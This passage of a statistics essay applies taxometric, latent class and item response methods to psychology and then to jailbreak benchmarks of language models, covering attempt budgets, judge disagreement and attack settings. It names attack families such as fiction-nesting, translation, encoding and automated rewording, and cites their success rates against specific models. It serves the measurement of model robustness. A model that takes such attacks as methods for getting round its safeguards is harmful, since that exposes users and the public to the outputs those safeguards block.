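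Checking these requirements is partly circular. To measure how far apart the groups are, the researcher first has to sort the cases into groups, usually with an existing diagnosis or cut-off. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* acknowledges that any such sorting assumes a class exists, and that a researcher who then finds a continuum should no longer trust the groups or their estimated sizes.

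Data that don't meet the method's requirements can still be informative. Kliem and colleagues note that difficulty in finding indicators with low within-group correlations may itself suggest a continuum. If one trait runs through the whole population, it also varies among people on the same side of a cut-off, so indicators that track it well will correlate there. In the gaming study, the indicators separated the supposed groups by more than two standard deviations, but they still correlated at 0.42 among adolescents below the diagnostic threshold. Toffalini and colleagues suggest that if the trait is continuous, it may be practically impossible to combine strong separation with low within-group correlation.

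### The record in psychology

The meta-analysis by Haslam and colleagues covers 317 findings from 183 articles that used the CCFI. Of these findings, 240 favoured a continuum, 53 favoured a class and 24 were ambiguous. The average CCFI was 0.40. None of the 17 areas covered, which included mood disorders, personality and substance use, clearly favoured classes. Mental disorders were not significantly more likely to look like classes than normal personality differences were.

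Haslam and colleagues also counted 185 findings from earlier studies that didn't use the CCFI. Of these, 58% supported a class, compared with 17% of findings from studies that used it. The difference was largest for schizotypy, the subject of Meehl's original conjecture, where 29 of 33 findings supported a class without the index, compared with one of 11 when it was used.

This is probably because researchers judged the curves by eye and accepted peaks that a continuum could also have produced. Data with few cases at one end, or with skewed indicators, give uneven curves whether or not a class exists, and someone who expects a class may see one. Comparison data simulated from a continuum with the same features show how uneven the curve would be without a class.

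This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two sets of studies used different data, and the studies with the CCFI are more recent and may be better in other ways. *Categories versus dimensions in personality and psychopathology* (Haslam, Holland and Kuppens, 2011) had already tried to allow for such differences. The original researchers had drawn taxonic conclusions in 39% of cases, and the review estimated that the true figure was 14%.

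Haslam and colleagues found no sign that categories were being missed in newer studies because samples had too few cases of a rare disorder to produce a peak. Larger samples did not give higher CCFIs. Clinical samples, in which disorders are much more common, averaged 0.40, and community samples averaged 0.41.

The taxometric method can detect classes. Independent studies found biological sex to be taxonic, as expected. Six psychological variables also met the researchers' criterion for plausible classes: alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder, problem gambling, autism, suicide risk and pedophilia. The criterion wasn't demanding, since for most of the six only one other research group had replicated the taxonic result, and the findings on pedophilia were split four to three.

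These results are a good reason to distrust a peak that nobody has compared with simulated data. They are much weaker evidence about how often classes occur outside psychology, for example among manufactured systems.

### Autism and the problem of mixed samples

Research on autism shows how much a taxometric result can depend on the sample and the indicators. In *Categorical versus dimensional structure of autism spectrum disorder*, Frazier, Chetcuti and colleagues (2023) combined seven samples of children and young people with autism, with other developmental conditions, or with neither. They built ten sets of indicators from eye-tracking, clinicians' observations and parents' questionnaires. The average CCFI was above 0.5 for all ten sets, and they concluded that autism is a category.

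The support was uneven, though. The averages ranged from 0.52 for one set of eye-tracking measures to 0.75 for two sets from a questionnaire. Four of the ten would count as ambiguous by the wider zone of 0.40 to 0.60. The estimated size of the class varied even more, from 34% to 84% of the sample.

Estimates of the class's size varied even when the people and the questionnaire stayed the same. The researchers grouped 16,755 participants' answers to one questionnaire into indicators in three ways. All three groupings gave a CCFI above 0.7, but the estimated sizes of the class were 37%, 54% and 84%. If there is one class with a definite size, at least two of these estimates are badly wrong. By Meehl's own standard, this disagreement should count against the finding, however high the CCFI is.

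James and colleagues analysed 1,139 adults' answers to a questionnaire about autistic traits. Many of the adults were students, and others were recruited online, including from forums about autism. All four procedures supported a class, with CCFIs between 0.67 and 0.86. However, MAXCOV, MAXEIG and L-Mode put the size of the class at 12% to 17%, while MAMBAC put it at 36%. These figures roughly match the shares of people above two cut-offs that earlier researchers had proposed for the questionnaire. James and colleagues suspected that there were more than two classes, and they found six when they used another kind of analysis that can look for any number of classes.

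Toffalini and colleagues reviewed both studies and argue that their samples may have created the class. Each sample combined people recruited in different ways, some because they had autism or an interest in it. Adding a large group from one end of a continuum to a general-population sample gives many people at that end and few just short of it, and this gap can look like a natural boundary.

To see how large the effect could be, Toffalini and colleagues simulated a purely continuous trait with three indicators and gave a diagnosis to anyone in the top 1%. A sample of 1,000 people from the general population would include only about ten diagnosed people, so they added another 1,000 diagnosed people. They repeated this 1,000 times. The median CCFI was 0.88 and the lowest was 0.80, so the procedures strongly favoured a class every time, although none existed. When all 2,000 people came from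 the general population, the median was 0.47.

The simulation is extreme, with half the sample from the top 1%, but Toffalini and colleagues consider it broadly in line with the studies they reviewed. Across 14 articles on autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), dyslexia and language impairment, researchers reached a taxonic conclusion in 20 of the 31 analyses with clear or suspected mixing, and in 8 of the 54 without it.

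Frazier and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They replied that their samples also included children with other conditions, who should fill the gap between autism and typical development, and that the result held within single samples. They also argued that their indicators' weak separation and high within-group correlations should have made a class harder to find. The simulation by Toffalini and colleagues casts doubt on this last argument, because its indicators correlated at about 0.60 among undiagnosed people, twice the recommended limit, and the procedures still found a class that wasn't there.

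Mixing doesn't always have this effect. One of the reviewed studies on ADHD mixed clinical and non-clinical cases and still found a continuum. In the meta-analysis by Haslam and colleagues, studies with mixed samples did not have significantly higher CCFIs overall. The effect probably depends on how many cases researchers add and how far those cases lie from the rest.

Simulated comparison data can't correct for a mixed sample, because the gap exists in the data. Researchers have to prevent the gap by recruiting everyone in the same way from the population they want to describe. Even then, the result may be unclear. In the unmixed simulations, the trait was continuous by construction, but the CCFI ranged from about 0.40 to 0.58, so many samples would have counted as ambiguous.

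The two autism studies therefore don't establish a class, but they don't establish a continuum either, since a real class would also produce high CCFIs in a mixed sample.

### Skewed indicators

Another long-standing criticism is that a continuum with skewed indicators can look like a small class. Suppose researchers measure symptoms of depression in the general population. Most people report none, so in the lower windows nearly everyone scores zero on both outputs, and the covariance is close to zero. In the upper windows people report various numbers of symptoms, and the covariance is higher. The curve rises towards the right, as it would with a small class of depressed people, but only because the questionnaire can't detect differences among people without symptoms.

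Ruscio, Ruscio and Keane (2004), in *Using Taxometric Analysis to Distinguish a Small Latent Taxon*, faced this problem when they tested whether a severe form of depression, involuntary defeat syndrome, was a class. They used items from a depression questionnaire as indicators, and the results were more consistent with a continuum. Their analysis of a clinical sample, in which the indicators weren't skewed, also supported a continuum.

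Simulated comparison data offer a more general defence, because both simulated populations have the same skewness as the real data. A rising curve then counts as evidence for a class only if it is closer to the curve from the simulated class than to the curve from the simulated continuum. The gaming study suggests this can work. Most adolescents reported few symptoms, so all the indicators were strongly skewed, but the CCFI still favoured a continuum.

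No comparison can separate a class from a continuum if the indicators are so skewed that both would give almost the same curve. The CCFI will then be close to 0.5, and researchers need better measures, such as questions that distinguish between people who have few symptoms.

### A choice between two models

The CCFI is a relative measure that compares only two possibilities. In the numerical example above, the real curve was 0.07 from the categorical curve and 0.25 from the dimensional one. If both distances were five times as large, neither simulation would resemble the data, but the CCFI would still be 0.78. The high accuracy in simulation studies doesn't resolve this problem, because the data in those studies always came from one of the two structures.

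There could also be more than two classes. Frazier and colleagues acknowledge that taxometric procedures can detect only one boundary at a time. With three classes, they might find one boundary and miss the other, or different procedures might find different boundaries. James and colleagues gave the latter explanation for their conflicting estimates.

Defenders of the method can reply that researchers may report an ambiguous result instead of choosing between a category and a continuum. Stamovlasis and colleagues did this when they studied how well schoolchildren understood that matter consists of particles. They expected at least two classes, because a child either has or hasn't grasped the scientific view. A latent class analysis, which assumes that classes exist, sorted 329 ninth-graders into two. The taxometric procedures gave CCFIs of 0.57, 0.44 and 0.62. They called this ambiguous and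 suggested that understanding might come suddenly for some children and gradually for others.

A CCFI near 0.5 is ambiguous, and reporting it as ambiguous is more honest than forcing a verdict. Such a value can result from weak indicators, a small sample, or a structure that is neither a simple class nor a simple continuum. To tell these apart, researchers have to specify the other possible structures and test how well each one fits the data.

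## Latent class, factor and mixture models

Taxometric procedures look for a boundary, but they don't fully describe how a hidden class or trait would produce the data. In other methods, the researcher writes that description as a statistical model, estimates its parameters and checks how well it fits. Stamovlasis and colleagues recommend using these methods alongside taxometrics. They also recommend comparing models with a categorical latent variable to models with a continuous one, because fitting only one kind assumes the answer.

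### Latent class analysis

Latent class analysis assumes that every case belongs to one of a fixed number of groups and that responses are independent within each group, a condition called local independence. Suppose 40% of language models are robust and respond safely to any given attack prompt 90% of the time. The others are brittle and respond safely 30% of the time. Once we know that a model is robust, its result on a role-play prompt doesn't help us predict its result on an encoded one.

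The probability of a set of results y₁, y₂ and so on is then a product within each class, added up over the classes:

P(y₁, y₂, …) = Σ P(class) × P(y₁ | class) × P(y₂ | class) × …

Suppose 40% of language models are robust and pass each prompt with probability 0.9, while the other 60% are brittle and pass each with probability 0.3. If a language model passes two prompts and fails a third, the robust class contributes 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.032, and the brittle class contributes 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.038. The probability that the language model is robust is the robust class's share of the total, which is 46%. In a latent class model, it still belongs to one class or the other, and if it passed eight prompts out of ten in total, the probability that it is robust would be 99%.

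The researcher doesn't know the sizes of the classes or their pass rates, so they look for the values that make the observed results most probable. They also have to choose the number of classes, usually by trying one, two, three and so on. The software will divide even a continuum into as many classes as the researcher specifies, so a two-class result is not evidence that two classes exist.

### Factor analysis and item response theory

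Factor analysis instead assumes a continuous scale, the factor. Each indicator, such as the success rate of one family of attacks, equals an average, plus a loading times the factor, plus an error. *Latent Variables Analysis in Person-Oriented Research* gives the covariances this implies. If the factor has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors are unrelated, the covariance of two indicators is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 give a covariance of 0.4. The usual analysis also assumes a single population whose members all have the same loadings.

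Item response theory does the same job for items that a test-taker either passes or fails. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, treated language models as the test-takers, benchmark prompts as the items and safe responses as the correct answers. They used the two-parameter formula:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the language model's ability, b is the prompt's difficulty and a is its discrimination. If the items are attack prompts, ability means resistance to attack, so a language model that is very good at mathematics can have a low θ. Difficulty is the ability at which a language model has an even chance of resisting the prompt. A strong attack has a high b because it succeeds even against fairly resistant language models. Discrimination is how sharply the chance of resisting rises with ability around that point. Researchers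 usually scale ability to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

If an attack prompt has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, a language model of average ability (θ = 0) passes it 12% of the time, and one with an ability of 1.5 passes it 73% of the time. If the discrimination were 0.5, the figures would be 38% and 56%, and results on the prompt would be much weaker evidence of which model is more robust.

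The formula accounts for which prompts a language model passed, so it can separate models that passed almost the same percentage. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) found that 67 of 77 language models scored above 95% on one set of prompts, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06.

Item response theory is closely related to latent class analysis. If θ could take only two values, each prompt would have two possible pass rates, one for each value of θ, and the result would be a two-class model. The choice between two classes and a continuous scale is therefore largely a choice about how θ is distributed.

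### Groups with variation inside them

Factor mixture models combine classes with a factor, so they allow for groups whose members also differ by degree. *Comparing factor mixture modeling and conditional Gaussian mixture variational autoencoders*, a study of students' cognitive profiles, used two versions. Both keep the loadings and the item thresholds, which act as difficulties, the same in every class. In the stricter version, the classes differ only in their average on the factor, and all members of a class have the same score. In the looser version, members of a class can have different scores. If the robust class averages 1 and the brittle class −1, the stricter version gives every language model a score of exactly 1 or −1, while the looser one might give the scores within each class a standard deviation of 0.5.

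The looser version fits more kinds of data, which makes its classes harder to interpret. Skew can produce false classes in these models, as it can in taxometric procedures, because two overlapping bell curves can add up to a single lopsided hump. For example, if most developers do a moderate amount of safety training and a few do a great deal, adding a small class of highly robust language models could improve the fit even though no boundary separates them from the rest.

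### Why fit alone often cannot decide

If the indicators are unrelated within two classes, the covariance formula from MAXCOV reduces to p(1 − p) × d₁ × d₂, where p is now one class's share of the whole sample. With one factor, the covariance is the product of the two loadings. The results are identical for every pair of indicators if

loading = d × √(p(1 − p))

Suppose 20% of language models form a robust class whose averages on three indicators differ from those of the other models by 2, 1.5 and 1, and that the indicators are uncorrelated within each class. The standard deviation of class membership is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, and multiplying the differences by 0.4 gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. A single continuous factor with these loadings and a variance of 1 produces the same covariances as the two classes, which are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The variances also match if the error variances are chosen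 accordingly. Testing more language models would therefore not help to distinguish the two classes from the continuous factor by their correlations.

The averages of two classes always lie on a line, and the averages of three classes lie on a plane. In general, the averages of K classes need at most K − 1 dimensions, and each dimension corresponds to one factor. Finding that one factor accounts for the correlations among attack success rates therefore doesn't rule out two classes, and needing two factors doesn't rule out three.

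Fitting models to the complete data uses more information than fitting them to the correlations, but very different models can still fit almost equally well. *The distribution of parent-reported autistic and subclinical ADHD traits in children* compared many models by their log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a fitted model gives to the data. A model with two factors and no classes reached −2743.6, while a model with one factor and two classes, with variation inside the classes, reached −2743.2. A standard test favoured two classes over one (p = 0.005), but adding a second factor improved the fit about as much as adding a second class.

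In the same results, the hybrid model with no variation within its two classes had a log-likelihood of −2903.5, identical to that of a plain two-class model. The two values had to match because a single factor can always fit two class averages exactly.

Models with more parameters tend to fit better for that reason alone, so researchers add a penalty for each parameter. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds 2 points per parameter, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) added about 5 in this sample. Lower totals are better. A six-class model with 89 parameters had a better AIC than the two-factor model with 21 (5,414 to 5,529) but a worse BIC (5,677 to 5,591), because BIC penalized the extra parameters more heavily.

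Missing results can also affect the comparison. Sterba (2017) used simulations to study how methods of handling missing data affect the choice between classes and factors. One common method fills the gaps as if all cases came from a single multivariate normal population, which comes close to assuming a continuum. This problem arises in tests of language models because judges sometimes fail to return a score. Of the 192 language models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested, 134 had a valid score for every item the researchers kept.

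### Evidence beyond the correlations

Covariances describe how pairs of indicators vary together. Higher moments describe a distribution's shape, including how lopsided it is and how heavy its tails are. Kurtosis, the usual measure of the tails, is 3 for a bell curve and 2.5 for an equal mixture of two bell curves whose averages are 2 standard deviations apart.

A latent profile model is a latent class model for continuous indicators. *On the relation between the linear factor model and the latent profile model* (2011) shows that a two-class profile model fitted to data from one normally distributed factor gets the variances right but underestimates the covariances. This is probably because two classes far enough apart to reproduce the covariances would make the distribution flatter than the data are, so the best fit is a compromise between matching the covariances and matching the distribution's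 shape.

The shape of a distribution is hard to measure with few cases. In a sample of 100 from a normal population, the estimate of kurtosis has a standard error of about 0.5, as large as the difference between 2.5 and 3. Using several indicators together helps, as it does in MAXCOV. But a continuous trait can also have an unusual shape, so a kurtosis of 2.5 would not by itself show that there were two groups.

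Predicting new results is a more direct test. Suppose one language model passes 39 of 40 prompts and another passes 34, and both almost certainly belong to the robust class. If there are only two classes, with no variation inside them, both should do equally well on the next 40 prompts. If robustness is a continuum, the language model that passed 39 should do better again. A researcher can fit both statistical models to some of the language models, give each statistical model half the results from the remaining language models, and see which predicts the other half more accurately. I think this deserves more weight than a small advantage on AIC or BIC, though it can't distinguish a continuum from a hybrid that makes nearly the same predictions.

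Small samples make even the scale unstable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that psychologists often have thousands of test-takers, while tests of language models have many prompts and far fewer models to take them. If a prompt happens to divide the models perfectly, with every model above some ability passing and every model below it failing, the estimate of its discrimination grows without limit, and the prompt looks like a boundary between classes. To see how much of this was chance, the researchers split the models into two halves and picked the 25 most discriminating prompts in one half. On the AdvBench benchmark, these prompts kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half. Adding assumptions that discouraged extreme values raised the figure to 68%.

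### The assumption of a normal trait

Most software for item response theory assumes that ability follows a bell curve. Suppose half of all language models have an ability of −1 and the other half have an ability of 1. The average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, matching the software's assumptions. But a bell curve with those values puts 38% of language models between −0.5 and 0.5, where there are none.

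Assuming that ability follows a curve with a single peak can hide the classes, because such a curve can't represent a gap between them. A language model that passes about half of a short, moderately difficult test gets an estimated ability near 0, even if it belongs to one of the groups and had an unusually good or bad run. With hundreds of prompts, each language model's own results outweigh the assumption, and two clusters may appear in the individual estimates. The estimates of difficulty and discrimination can still be wrong, because the software calculated them using the single-peaked curve.

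*Multidimensional Item Response Theory under General Latent Distributions* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists subgroups, selection and ceiling effects among the reasons a trait may not be normally distributed. Older methods replace the normal distribution with a skewed one or a mixture of distributions, but the results can depend heavily on choices such as the number of distributions in the mixture. Cui and colleagues instead take random draws from a normal distribution and pass them through a reversible function, which a neural network learns from the responses. The function can stretch some parts of the range and squeeze others, so that one peak becomes two. The method estimates this function and the item properties together. In simulations, it recovered the item properties and the traits better when the true distribution wasn't normal.

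A free-form distribution can have two peaks, but two peaks don't establish that there are two classes. On a single scale, a reversible function of this kind can make the dip between two peaks very deep but never completely empty. The shape also depends on the S-curve in the item response formula, because a different curve would stretch the scale differently. In a small sample, a flexible method may also fit peaks that are due to chance.

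### Classes that reflect the prompts

Mixture item response models go further than the hybrids above by letting each prompt's parameters differ between classes. They can find groups of language models that respond differently to particular prompts but are otherwise equally robust. Suppose a benchmark contains many encoded requests. Some language models can't decode them and reply with harmless nonsense, which a judge counts as a pass. A mixture model might separate the language models that can read the encoding from those that can't, and a careless reader might mistake the second group's inability for robustness.

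Psychometricians say that an item functions differentially if people with the same ability have different chances of passing it because they belong to different groups. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, explain why the responses alone can't separate this from a real difference in ability. Their example has five items, which could be five attack prompts. Compared with the first group, the second has the same log-odds of passing prompts 1 to 3, and higher log-odds on the other two. If the groups have equal ability on the first description, there are at least two ways to describe the same results:

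| Prompt | Observed difference in log-odds | Effect of the prompt if the groups are equally robust | Effect of the prompt if the second group is 0.8 more robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Both descriptions predict the same responses, so more data of the same kind can't distinguish them. The researcher needs an anchor, an item known to work the same way in both groups. If prompt 1 is the anchor, the groups are equally robust. If the researcher wrongly chooses prompt 5, the second group appears more robust and the three ordinary prompts appear biased against it.

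Without a known anchor, the researcher can assume that most items work the same way in every group and prefer the description with the fewest or smallest exceptions. This approach gives the right answer here because three of the five prompts are ordinary, but it would fail if most of the prompts shared a quirk, which could easily happen in a benchmark that relies on one family of attacks.

The problem grows when the groups are also unknown. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) presents a hybrid model that estimates the classes together with the unusual items, which differ between classes in difficulty, discrimination or both. Each class has its own average ability and spread. Without anchors, the responses don't determine a class's average or spread relative to the others, so the method assumes that unusual items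 are rare. Wallin and Huang describe the classes it finds as response groups whose meaning needs outside validation.

In research on people, such groups sometimes reflect habits of answering. *The use of latent variable mixture models to identify invariant items* mentions classes of respondents who give socially desirable answers. A group of language models might similarly share a style of refusal that one judge recognises and another misses. Latent class analysis may also add a class to account for near-duplicate prompts, because results on, say, five wordings of the same request will be correlated even within a class.

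A researcher can test for these explanations by removing one family of attacks at a time and refitting the statistical model. If the classes disappear when the encoded prompts are removed, they probably reflected the encoding. If the same language models are still grouped together whichever family is removed, and also under a different judge, the evidence for a difference in robustness is much stronger, particularly if the grouping matches an independently known fact, such as whether the developer uses a filter.

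## How the success-rate measure can create or hide classes

Taxometric procedures and latent variable models both start from a table of scores, which for language models are usually attack success rates. These rates depend on how many attempts the attacker gets, which judge checks the responses and which version of an attack the researchers run. Each of these choices can make a continuous range of robustness look like two groups of models, or make two groups look like one.

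### The attempt budget

If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

The table applies this formula to four models, assuming that every request is equally hard.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
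|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 65% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An attack attempt is ten times as likely to succeed against each model as against the one above it. With a single attempt, the attack success rate is 1% or less for three of the four models. With 100 attempts, the rates range from 1% to 100%, and with 10,000, only the first model's rate is noticeably different from the others.

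In a larger population of models, the number of attempts allowed can create two apparent groups. Suppose the success rates per attempt run from 0.001% to 10%, with the same number of models in each tenfold range. With 100 attempts, the attack success rate is below 20% for 59% of the models, above 80% for another 20%, and between the two for only 21%. A plot of these rates would have a peak at each end, even though the per-attempt rates have no gap. With a single attempt, the same models would form one peak near zero.

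A badly chosen number of attempts can also hide classes. Suppose attacks succeed 0.01% of the time against one class of models and 0.1% of the time against another. With 50 requests and one attempt per request, nearly every model in both classes scores 0%. With 1,000 attempts per request, the classes score about 10% and 63%, and with 100,000, both score about 100%.

### The same average from different requests

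Some requests are harder than others, which affects the success rate when an attacker can try again. Suppose two models both have a 10% attack success rate on a single attempt. Against the first, a tenth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do. Against the second, every request succeeds a tenth of the time. With 50 attempts per request, the first model's rate is still 10%, but the second's rises to 99%.

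Actual models seem to lie between these extremes. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests, with no attack added, to four small open-weight models. Each model answered every request 20 times, under different random seeds and temperatures (temperature controls how random the answers are). Depending on the model, the judge's verdict changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. Some of these changes were errors by the judge, but 20 answers are too few to reveal rare failures. If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, all 20 answers will be safe 82% of the time.

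Chouldechova and colleagues showed how much the spread of success rates across requests can matter. They collected 49 answers to each of 100 requests from two Llama 2 models, and repeated this under 49 combinations of settings. The share of single answers the judge counted as harmful stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose with the temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed but gave a small chance to others that had had almost none. A 3% chance per attempt becomes a 78% chance of at least one success over 49 attempts.

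Differences in spread can even reverse which of two models looks more robust. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and fitted a curve to the success rates of the individual requests. For an attack that randomly alters the letters of a request, the fitted curves give a single attempt about a 15% chance of success against GPT-4.1-mini and 5% against Llama-3.1-8B. With 1,000 attempts, the measured rates were 92.6% and 97.6%, so Llama went from looking three times as robust to being slightly easier to break. This is probably because, according to the curves, about 11% of requests had less than one chance in 1,000 of succeeding per attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 3% against Llama.

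Another attack in the same study gave results close to those of the invented model on which a tenth of requests always succeed. Against GPT-4.1-mini, most requests either almost never succeeded or almost always did, so the fitted curve has a peak at each end. These peaks describe requests put to one model, so they are not evidence of two classes of model. The fitted curves passed a statistical check of fit for only 9 of the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge.

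Because requests differ in difficulty, the score on a whole benchmark doesn't follow the formula above, even when each request does. The hardest requests slow the rise of the average, as in the polynomial regime described earlier. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in jailbreaking data for several models, but not for Llama 3 8B. Its score rose much faster because attacks on it succeeded on every request within the budget, but the faster rise could easily be mistaken for a difference in kind.

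### One peak in the trait, two in the score

Success rates expressed as percentages can form two peaks across models even when the attacker gets a single attempt. Suppose the log-odds of success, log(p / (1 − p)), follow a bell curve across models, centered on 0. Log-odds of 0, 2, 4 and 6 correspond to success rates of 50%, 88%, 98% and 99.8%. Equal steps in log-odds away from 0 change the success rate by fewer and fewer percentage points, so models far from the middle cluster near 0% or 100%.

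To convert the bell curve into a curve over percentages, one divides its height at each point by p(1 − p). Moving away from 50% lowers the bell curve, but it also makes p(1 − p) smaller, which raises the result. If x is the log-odds, then close to the middle:

1. The logarithm of the bell curve's height falls by x² / (2σ²).
2. Dividing by p(1 − p) adds about x² / 4.
3. The gain exceeds the loss when σ² is greater than 2, and 50% is then the low point between two peaks.

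The table gives the share of models in each fifth of the percentage scale.

| Variance of the log-odds | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 26% | 31% | 26% | 8% |
| 4 | 24% | 18% | 16% | 18% | 24% |
| 9 | 32% | 12% | 11% | 12% | 32% |

All three populations have a single peak in log-odds. If the mean log-odds isn't 0, the variance must be larger for the success rates to have two peaks. With a variance of 4, for example, they have two peaks only if the median model's success rate is between about 26% and 74%.

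The same thing can happen in item response theory, where the log-odds of passing a prompt are a(θ − b), with θ for ability, a for the prompt's discrimination and b for its difficulty. If ability has a standard deviation of 1 and all the prompts have the same discrimination and an average difficulty, the log-odds have a variance of a². Any discrimination above about 1.4 then turns a bell curve of ability into a two-peaked distribution of scores. This is a problem because test designers prefer prompts that discriminate sharply. Psychometricians have known about the general problem since the 1950s. *A Theory of Test Scores and Their Relation to the Trait Measured* (1951) starts from the fact that a test's items can sharply affect the shape of the score distribution. Lord (1952), in *A Theory of Test Scores*, showed that the relation between score and trait depends on how difficult the items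 are and how strongly they correlate.

Percentages can also hide real groups. Suppose two classes of model have average log-odds of −7 and −4, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each. The averages are six standard deviations apart, so the classes hardly overlap. Converted to percentages, the averages are 0.09% and 1.8%, and nearly all the models score below 5%. A histogram with bars five percentage points wide would therefore put almost every model in the first bar.

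The choice of attack has similar effects, because a stronger attack moves every model up the S-shaped curve. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 200 HarmBench requests, allowing every attack up to 100 calls to the model. The four attacks below all use a second language model to write the prompts.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o | Two gpt-oss models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
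| GPTFuzzer | 78.5% | 82.5% | 15% | 27% and 15.5% |
| PAIR | 79.5% | 74.5% | 78.5% | 41% and 30.5% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 92% | 89.5% | 72.5% | 38.5% and 16% |
| ReNeLLM | 99% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 99.5% and 97% |

GPTFuzzer and PAIR each seem to split the models into two groups, but GPT-4o is in the robust group under GPTFuzzer and in the brittle group under PAIR. The models' success rates are spread out under AutoDAN-Turbo and almost identical under ReNeLLM. Five models are far too few to test for classes. Still, someone who ran only one of these attacks could have formed a confident impression that would have been quite different with another attack.

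### What different judges count

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks against Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 requests. Their three judges were a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier and a language model following written instructions. The judges' results differed most for the attack that translates the request into a less common language. Across the three models, this attack succeeded 96.0% of the time according to the phrase list, 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% according to the language model. It ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. The researchers read Vicuna's 50 final responses and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

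The judges differ in more than strictness. The language model was the strictest judge of the translations, yet it counted an attack that sets requests inside layers of fiction as successful 37.3% of the time, while the classifier never did. Lowering every score by the same factor therefore wouldn't make the judges agree.

The judge's effect on the apparent classes is clearest for an attack that repeatedly rewords the request. With the phrase list as judge, the attack succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna, 100% against Qwen3 and 66% against Llama 2, which suggests that Qwen3 belongs with Vicuna. With the language model as judge, the rates were 64%, 4% and 0%, which suggests that Qwen3 belongs with Llama 2 instead.

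The study also gives an example of two attacks swapping rank when their budgets changed. Against Vicuna, rewording succeeded 64% of the time and the fictional attack 32%, but rewording could use up to 25 responses per request and the fictional attack only one. When both could use up to five, the fictional attack succeeded 66% of the time and rewording 16%. The budget may not explain the whole reversal, because the researchers also cut the number of separate searches in the rewording attack from five to one.

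In another experiment, the researchers sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 unaltered, 100 times each, at the default temperature of a popular program for running models. In the main benchmark, one unaltered attempt per request had scored 0% with all three judges. With 100 attempts, the score was 100% according to the phrase list, 80% according to the classifier and 50% according to the language model. The researchers estimated about 42% from an informal reading. Some of the answers that passed the phrase list were incoherent text that merely contained words from the request.

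More attempts give the judge more chances to make mistakes, and the formula for the attempt budget applies to these mistakes too. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe responses would report a success rate of 39.5% over 50 attempts, even if the model never produced a harmful response. If the judge had more trouble with some models' style of refusal, and wrongly flagged 0.1% of responses from half the models and 3% from the other half, equally safe models would score about 5% and 78%. The models would appear to fall into two classes, and testing more of them would strengthen that impression.

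Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier finding that two judges often mistook a distinctive safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They also give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems. A judge that correctly labels 80% of each system's responses still gives them success rates of 46% and 60%, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

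Nguyen and colleagues tested three small models, two of them fairly old, and did not repeat the whole experiment, so they make no claim of statistical significance. Nobody had independently checked their language-model judge in this setting, and some attacks used that same model to write or select prompts. These limits make the study a poor guide to how robust current systems are, but they do little to weaken its main result, because a gap between 144 and 4 successes out of 150 is much too large to be due to chance.

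### Settings of the same attack

Even with a fixed judge, an attack usually has settings to choose. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (May 2026), Maple, Kumar and Tapwal tested many settings of two attacks on 100 HarmBench requests. They compared the best success rate of any single setting, the mean over all settings, and the union, which is the share of requests that succeeded under at least one setting. The results for an encoding-based attack with 36 settings were as follows:

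| Model | Mean | Best | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |

All three models look fairly robust by the mean success rate. They are spread almost evenly by the best setting, but two are near the top and one is well below by the union. The gaps between these measures were smaller for PAIR, which had nine settings. Against Mistral-7B, its mean success rate was 39.7%, its best setting succeeded 69% of the time, and its union was 88%.

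An attack's mean success rate depends on which settings the researchers include. On Mistral-7B, 15 of the 36 settings of the encoding attack never succeeded, and without them the mean would be 27%. The six most successful settings, at 49% to 81%, were the ones that left the text unencoded. The settings that encoded it may have scored low partly because small models can't read the encoding.

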